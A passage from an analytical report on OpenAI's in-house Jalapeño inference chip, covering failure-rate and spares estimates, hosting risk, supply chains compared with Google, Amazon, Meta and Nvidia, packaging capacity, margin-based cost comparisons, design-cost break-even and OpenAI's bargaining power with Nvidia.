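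The failure rate also determines how many spares a host needs. If 2% of chips fail each year, a 100-megawatt site would lose about 1,600 annually, or 31 per week. If technicians replace the whole eight-chip tray each time and a repair takes a week, about 31 trays will be in repair on an average day. If repairs take a month, the number rises to more than 130.

If the reported $18 billion for the first phase covers only the 1.04 million chips in 1.3 gigawatts, each chip costs about $17,300, and the eight in one of those trays cost about $138,000. Hosts can't buy replacements from another company's surplus, as they could with Nvidia GPUs, so OpenAI has to order enough spares before TSMC stops making this version of the chip.

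A small trial can give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Eight systems contain 1,024 chips, of which about three would fail over two months at an annual rate of 2%. But if OpenAI saw three failures, the true annual rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.2% (a 95% confidence interval). At a 100-megawatt site, that range corresponds to about 300 to 4,200 failures per year. A trial of 64 systems would narrow the range to about 1.3% to 2.9%.

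The trial is better at finding design faults that affect every rack. If a coolant fitting leaks after ten weeks, OpenAI would much rather replace it in eight systems than in 625. Some faults take years to appear, though. Data from A0 chips may not fully apply to B0, but the boards, cables and cooling are probably similar enough for most of the results to carry over.

A broken system also ties up scarce power. If 5% of a 100-megawatt site is waiting for repairs, 5 megawatts of capacity does no useful work. That loss would cancel a quarter of the 25% gain in work per watt expected from B0.

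### What internal use means for the hosts

OpenAI has no plans to offer Jalapeño to other companies. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, told Axios in August that OpenAI needed so many of the chips that it "can't imagine when" it could sell them. Outside customers will use them through ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products. A data center hosting the chips can't rent spare capacity on them to another AI company without OpenAI's agreement.

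The host therefore depends on a single customer. A company that owns only the building takes less risk, because it could replace the racks with someone else's if OpenAI left. Shan and colleagues compare a Jalapeño system's power draw to that of a double-width Nvidia GB300 rack, so much of the electrical equipment might be reusable. Microsoft would take a greater risk if it bought the chips, since few other companies could use them. This may be one reason it hesitated.

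The building is also expensive to finance. SB Energy is seeking to borrow billions of dollars for the Texas project, and lenders have discussed interest rates in the high teens, though the parties have not agreed on a rate. At 18%, a $3 billion loan would cost $540 million in interest in the first year, compared with $210 million at 7%. SB Energy would have to recover the interest through OpenAI's rent, which could offset some of the savings from a cheaper chip. Broadcom considered providing credit support, according to Faisal, but its current role is unclear.

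Microsoft may have rights to Jalapeño's design that other hosts lack. It kept rights to OpenAI's intellectual property in data center hardware under the companies' October 2025 agreement. They amended the agreement in April 2026, and neither company has said whether those rights cover Jalapeño. If they do, Microsoft might be able to use parts of the design in its own hardware, even though OpenAI isn't selling the chip.

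## How this route compares with other AI chips

Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips and hire other companies to help make them. Nvidia designs its chips for sale to anyone. TSMC fabricates all of these chips, so the routes differ mainly in who turns the design into a layout that can be manufactured and who owns the finished machines.

### Five supply chains

The table shows the arrangements in 2026. Much of it draws on Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

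| Task | Jalapeño | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | Meta MTIA | Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | OpenAI | Google | Amazon's Annapurna Labs | Meta | Nvidia |
| Silicon implementation | Broadcom | Broadcom (TPU 8i); Google and MediaTek (TPU 8t) | Annapurna Labs, with Marvell | Broadcom | Nvidia |
| Fabrication | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC; reportedly also Intel from 2028 | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
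| Racks | Celestica | Contract manufacturers | Contract manufacturers | Contract manufacturers | Foxconn, Dell and other server makers |
| Owner of the systems | OpenAI, a host or a finance company (unsettled) | Google and some outside buyers | Mostly Amazon, which rents them out | Meta | Whoever buys them |

Jalapeño's route most resembles that of Google's TPU 8i, an inference chip that Broadcom also implemented. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom was Google's only design partner from 2015 until December 2025, when the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined the program. For the TPU 8t, a training chip, Google designs the compute die itself and MediaTek provides the input/output die, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026).

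Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, so it does more of the work in-house than OpenAI or Meta does. Nvidia does its own implementation and designs the switches and much of the rack.

Less is publicly known about who builds the racks. In July, Celestica reported fast growth in a program to build AI computers for an unnamed hyperscaler, so OpenAI probably shares its rack builder with one of the other chip designers in this comparison.

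Google long kept TPUs in its own data centers, but customers can now buy them outright. That gives outside programmers a reason to learn to use them. Jalapeño has no outside buyers, so OpenAI has to develop nearly all the software itself. TechInsights considers that immature software a weak point.

### Dependence on Nvidia

A company with its own chip can buy fewer GPUs, but it still needs many of the same suppliers as Nvidia. Packaging shows this most clearly. Tom's Hardware gives these shares of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026:

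| Company | CoWoS wafers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 595,000 | 60% |
| Broadcom | About 150,000 | 15% |
| AMD | About 105,000 | 11% |

At 20 packages per wafer, the 1.04 million Jalapeño chips planned for 2027 would need 52,000 CoWoS wafers, or about a third of Broadcom's 2026 share. Broadcom also has to supply Google, Meta and Anthropic. According to StatementDog, Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, nearly four times OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño.

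Broadcom's share of wafers should grow because TSMC is expanding quickly. TSMC aimed to raise its CoWoS capacity from 65,000–75,000 wafers per month in 2025 to 120,000–130,000 in 2026. But *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) reported in June that TSMC had already sold that capacity through 2027.

Even so, having its own chip helps OpenAI in a shortage. If it bought only from Nvidia, it would depend on how Nvidia divided its GPUs among many customers. With Jalapeño, OpenAI also benefits from Broadcom's reserved capacity, and its AMD deal gives it a claim on AMD's. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD together hold about 86% of TSMC's CoWoS wafers. Having three suppliers protects OpenAI if one runs late or favors another customer, but not if an earthquake stops TSMC's factories.

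Jalapeño uses HBM4 memory, as Nvidia's Rubin does, so OpenAI competes with Nvidia for memory more directly than the makers of some other custom chips do. Trainium3 and Microsoft's Maia 200 use HBM3E, the previous generation, and Tom's Hardware reports that both eighth-generation TPUs do too.

Google has gone furthest in finding alternatives. James reports that Google has booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Intel's method, EMIB, sets small silicon bridges into the substrate beneath the dies, so the package doesn't need a full interposer. EMIB could relieve the CoWoS shortage, but Counterpoint Research wrote in April that the version proposed for a future TPU was still being qualified and wasn't due to enter mass production until late 2027.

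Google is also adding design partners. Marvell has agreed to help Google develop custom chips, and AMD may work on a tenth-generation TPU, according to TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race* (2026). Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, also describes that generation as the work of several suppliers.

OpenAI would find it hard to copy this soon. Google had worked with Broadcom for about a decade before it brought in MediaTek, and Google's orders are much larger. DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who say TPU orders now keep Google among their top three customers.

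For now, OpenAI has replaced some of its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Broadcom. It has more control than a GPU buyer because it decides what the chip contains and could hire another firm with suitable high-speed links to implement a later generation.

### Cost compared with Nvidia's GPUs

Tan told investors in September that Jalapeño can run frontier models "at half the cost of a GPU". He did not specify which GPU, or whether he meant the price of the chip or the cost of running a model on it. Tan is not a neutral source, since his company, Broadcom, sells the chip, but the two suppliers' profit margins suggest that OpenAI does save money.

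StatementDog's transcript gives a gross margin of 76% for Broadcom's chip division. This must be a mistake for 67%, because the division's operating profit was 61% of revenue and its operating expenses were 6%, which add up to 67%.

The margin on custom accelerators is probably lower. They brought in about $12.2 billion of the division's $20.8 billion in revenue. If Broadcom's other chips had a margin of 75% to 80%, the accelerators' margin was about 58% to 61%. Nvidia's overall gross margin has been around 75% in recent years.

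A difference of 15 percentage points has a large effect on the price:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

| Gross margin | Price of a chip that costs $6,000 to make |
|---|---|
| 75%, roughly Nvidia's | $24,000 |
| 67%, Broadcom's whole chip division | $18,200 |
| 60%, estimated for Broadcom's accelerators | $15,000 |
| 50% | $12,000 |

The $6,000 figure is invented. At the estimated margin, OpenAI would pay about 38% less than for an Nvidia chip with the same production cost. Broadcom would have to accept a 50% margin to halve the price through margin alone. The rest of Tan's claimed saving would have to come from a chip that costs less to make for the same amount of work.

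*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) points out that Nvidia also earns a margin on the processors, switches and cables around its GPUs. OpenAI buys many of those parts separately. Celestica adds relatively little profit to the price of a rack, since its operating margin was only 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI still pays Broadcom's margin on the switch chips.

Broadcom may also charge a markup on the memory. Counterpoint Research reports that Broadcom adds 15% to 20% to the price of memory it buys for customers. If the six stacks in a Jalapeño package cost $3,000, the markup would be $450 to $600 per chip, or $470 million to $620 million for the 2027 chips. Google avoids the markup on the TPU 8t by buying the memory itself, and OpenAI may do the same.

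CRN wrote that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, which seems to contradict Counterpoint Research. But on the same call, Broadcom's finance chief attributed its falling margin partly to the "increasing memory content" of its accelerators, so at least some of the memory must pass through Broadcom's accounts.

### What the TPU's costs suggest

Google's TPU is better evidence than any margin calculation because outsiders have measured its performance. Patel and colleagues estimated that Google's total cost of ownership, which includes buying and running the chip, was about 44% lower for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, than for Nvidia's GB200. Ironwood's peak arithmetic speed is about 10% lower, so the saving per unit of peak computing is closer to 38%.

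The difference narrows when customers buy TPUs from Google, which adds its own margin. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, compared Ironwood with two Nvidia Blackwell chips on an open-weight model. They used eight-bit numbers on all three, and estimated costs for a large outside buyer. When each user received 100 tokens per second, the results were:

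| Chip | Cost per million tokens | Saving with Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | $0.181 | n/a |
| Nvidia B200 | $0.222 | 19% |
| Nvidia B300 | $0.276 | 34% |

Nvidia's chips still lead with four-bit numbers, because Ironwood has no circuits for that format. At medium response times, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips that ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips also did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood, even with the TPU priced at Google's internal cost. Ibarra and colleagues expect better software to close that gap.

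Custom chips can be cheaper, but the savings depend on the model, the number format and how long users are willing to wait. Jalapeño has circuits for four-bit numbers, so it should not have Ironwood's main disadvantage. But its real competitor is Rubin. Based on Nvidia's performance claims, Shan and colleagues estimate that a Rubin rack produces 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Even a chip at half the price of Blackwell could be a poor deal if it did much less work than Rubin, but Jalapeño's lead in the first comparisons with Rubin makes that unlikely for now.

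The head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, said Google's AI servers pay for themselves in less than two years overall, and those with in-house chips in less than one (Liu, 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year, creating upside for MediaTek*). OpenAI may not recover its costs as quickly, because Google has spread the fixed costs of its program over many generations of TPUs.

### Design costs and sales volume

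OpenAI has to pay its engineers, Broadcom's design fees and the cost of masks, however many chips it makes. It has not published the total. In the margin example, each chip saves $9,000 compared with an equivalent Nvidia chip, which gives these results for two possible program costs:

| Cost of developing the chip | Cost per chip, over 100,000 chips | Cost per chip, over 1.04 million chips | Chips needed to break even |
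|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10,000 | $960 | 111,000 (0.14 gigawatts) |
| $3 billion | $30,000 | $2,900 | 333,000 (0.42 gigawatts) |

The 2027 plan is large enough for OpenAI to recover either sum. But if OpenAI stopped after 100,000 chips, even a $1 billion program would lose money. Google, Amazon and Meta can afford custom chips because they use so many of them, while most companies don't use enough to recover the cost.

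Frequent new generations make this harder because each adds design costs. Meta plans a new MTIA chip about every six months. Broadcom expects to deliver three generations to Meta by the end of 2027 and to reach 3 gigawatts through 2028. That is about 1 gigawatt per generation, similar to Jalapeño's 1.3 gigawatts.

Chips are also only part of a data center's cost. Tan told analysts that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years and linked this to about 30 gigawatts. That is about $11.7 billion per gigawatt, including networking chips, or a third of the $35 billion raised for Anthropic's first gigawatt. If equivalent Nvidia chips cost twice as much and everything else stayed the same, the total would be $46.7 billion, so using chips at half the price would cut the total by 25%.

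### How quickly a new entrant can move

OpenAI went from its first chip hires to tape-out in about 16 months and produced a competitive chip, which Shan and colleagues write is unusual for a first generation. OpenAI could hire Broadcom, which already knew how to implement an AI accelerator, and Celestica, which already built AI racks.

Several other companies had access to similar partners and still ran into trouble. Most of these examples come from Tom's Hardware's overview:

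| Program | What happened | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia 100 | Never ran production AI services at scale | Designed more for image processing than for generative AI |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | About six months late; in use since January 2026 | Design changes requested by OpenAI; staff turnover |
| Tesla Dojo | Tesla disbanded the team in August 2025 | Tesla chose to concentrate on another of its chips |
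| Amazon Trainium4 | Moved from late 2026 or early 2027 to the second half of 2027 | Not given; Amazon also raised its performance targets |

TSMC fabricated both Maia chips and the Dojo chip, so a good foundry was not enough for them to succeed. Maia 100 suggests that a company can get working silicon on schedule and still have the wrong chip. Intel sells its Gaudi 3 to other companies. That chip's problem was instead immature software, and Intel cut its shipment goals by more than 30% in 2024.

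OpenAI was better placed than Microsoft to avoid the problem that delayed Maia 200. Microsoft's simulations of that chip became unstable when its engineers had to add changes that OpenAI requested. Jalapeño's engineers worked for the company that would run the models, although their own late changes could still have caused the same problem.

Trainium4's delay may be partly Amazon's choice. In December 2025, Amazon promised six times Trainium3's computing performance and four times its memory bandwidth. A year later, it promised ten times the performance and five times the bandwidth (凤凰网, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*, 2026). Amazon launched Trainium3SR, a version for faster inference, on December 1 (Dotson, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances*, 2026).

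Amazon also used AI agents in its chip design. The agents ran hundreds of experiments in parallel, and circuit work that had previously taken months took them less than a week. One important training circuit became 30% more energy-efficient. OpenAI's use of AI in chip design may therefore help it keep up with its competitors more than overtake them.

The choice of partner also affects the schedule. Tan told investors that Broadcom was shipping the TPU 8i before MediaTek shipped the 8t, even though work on the 8t had begun earlier. Tan was criticizing a competitor, but his claim is consistent with what MediaTek's chief executive said in July, that the company's first custom AI chip would enter mass production in the fourth quarter. Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i by August 2.

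Jalapeño's development speed looks less unusual over the whole program. Google decided in 2013 that it needed its own AI chip and put the first TPU into production in 2016, according to Patel and colleagues. OpenAI began hiring in mid-2024 and expects volume production in 2027, so it would also take about three years. That is impressive because Jalapeño is much more complicated than the first TPU, but even with existing partners, OpenAI still needs time for fabrication, testing and rack production.

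Not every newcomer could take this route. OpenAI had experienced TPU engineers, a lot of money and a large enough order to interest Broadcom, which has only six customers for custom accelerators. A startup planning to buy 10,000 chips would have much more trouble reserving capacity at TSMC.

### Independence or bargaining power

TechInsights thinks Jalapeño will lower OpenAI's inference costs and strengthen its negotiating position, but will not replace Nvidia. OpenAI would run new or heavily used models on Jalapeño where that saves money, and leave many existing services on their current hardware. Business customers often build products around a particular model, so OpenAI has to keep older models running for years.

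A credible alternative to Nvidia can save a company money. Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them. They argue that Nvidia would rather invest in AI companies than cut its prices, because lower prices would reduce its margin and alarm investors.

For example, if OpenAI bought $50 billion of Nvidia systems and Nvidia bought $15 billion of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI's net cash payment would be $35 billion, or 30% less. Nvidia would get the shares in return, so this isn't quite a discount. It is also hard to tell how much the threat of TPUs contributed to the deal. Nvidia had other reasons to invest in a major customer, and it had known since at least October 2024 that OpenAI was working on its own chip.

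Jalapeño should strengthen OpenAI's threat to switch from Nvidia, because OpenAI now has a working chip and a contract for 1.3 gigawatts. But the threat is less effective while parts are scarce, because OpenAI can't quickly double its Jalapeño order if TSMC has no spare packaging capacity, and Nvidia can sell its GPUs to someone else.

The case for real independence depends on Broadcom's forecast of 5 gigawatts or more for OpenAI in 2028, which would make OpenAI its second-largest accelerator customer. Tan also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to eventually run their own data centers, as the hyperscalers do. Jalapeño can run many kinds of model, so OpenAI would not have to limit it to a few special cases.

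The consulting firm Deloitte projected that inference would account for two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI's computing followed the same split and Jalapeño eventually handled all of the company's inference, the remaining third would still have to run on other chips. Google has avoided this limit by also using its TPUs for training, and it trained Gemini 3 entirely on them.

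OpenAI is also making large commitments to other suppliers. TechInsights reports that OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia may cover up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. OpenAI also has a deal for 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Adding that deal to the 2025 agreements with AMD and Nvidia lowers Broadcom's share of the planned gigawatts to about 36%.

Nvidia's help with financing ties OpenAI more closely to Nvidia. TrendForce, citing Reuters, puts Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus at up to $105 billion. OpenAI can't install Jalapeño there. Patel and colleagues say that neoclouds Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave, also have a reason to avoid competing hardware. This could leave OpenAI with fewer companies willing to host its chip.

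The other chip designers also still buy from Nvidia. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, even though it has already deployed more than a million Trainium chips. Meta agreed in February to buy "millions" of Nvidia chips. Amazon needs GPUs partly because its cloud customers ask for them, a reason that doesn't apply to OpenAI. Meta's case is closer to OpenAI's, since it uses MTIA mainly for inference and trains its most advanced models on Nvidia's chips.

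Through 2027, OpenAI is likely to gain more bargaining power than independence. If it reaches 5 gigawatts in 2028, it could run much of its inference without Nvidia, but it would still need Nvidia or another supplier for training unless it also develops a training chip.
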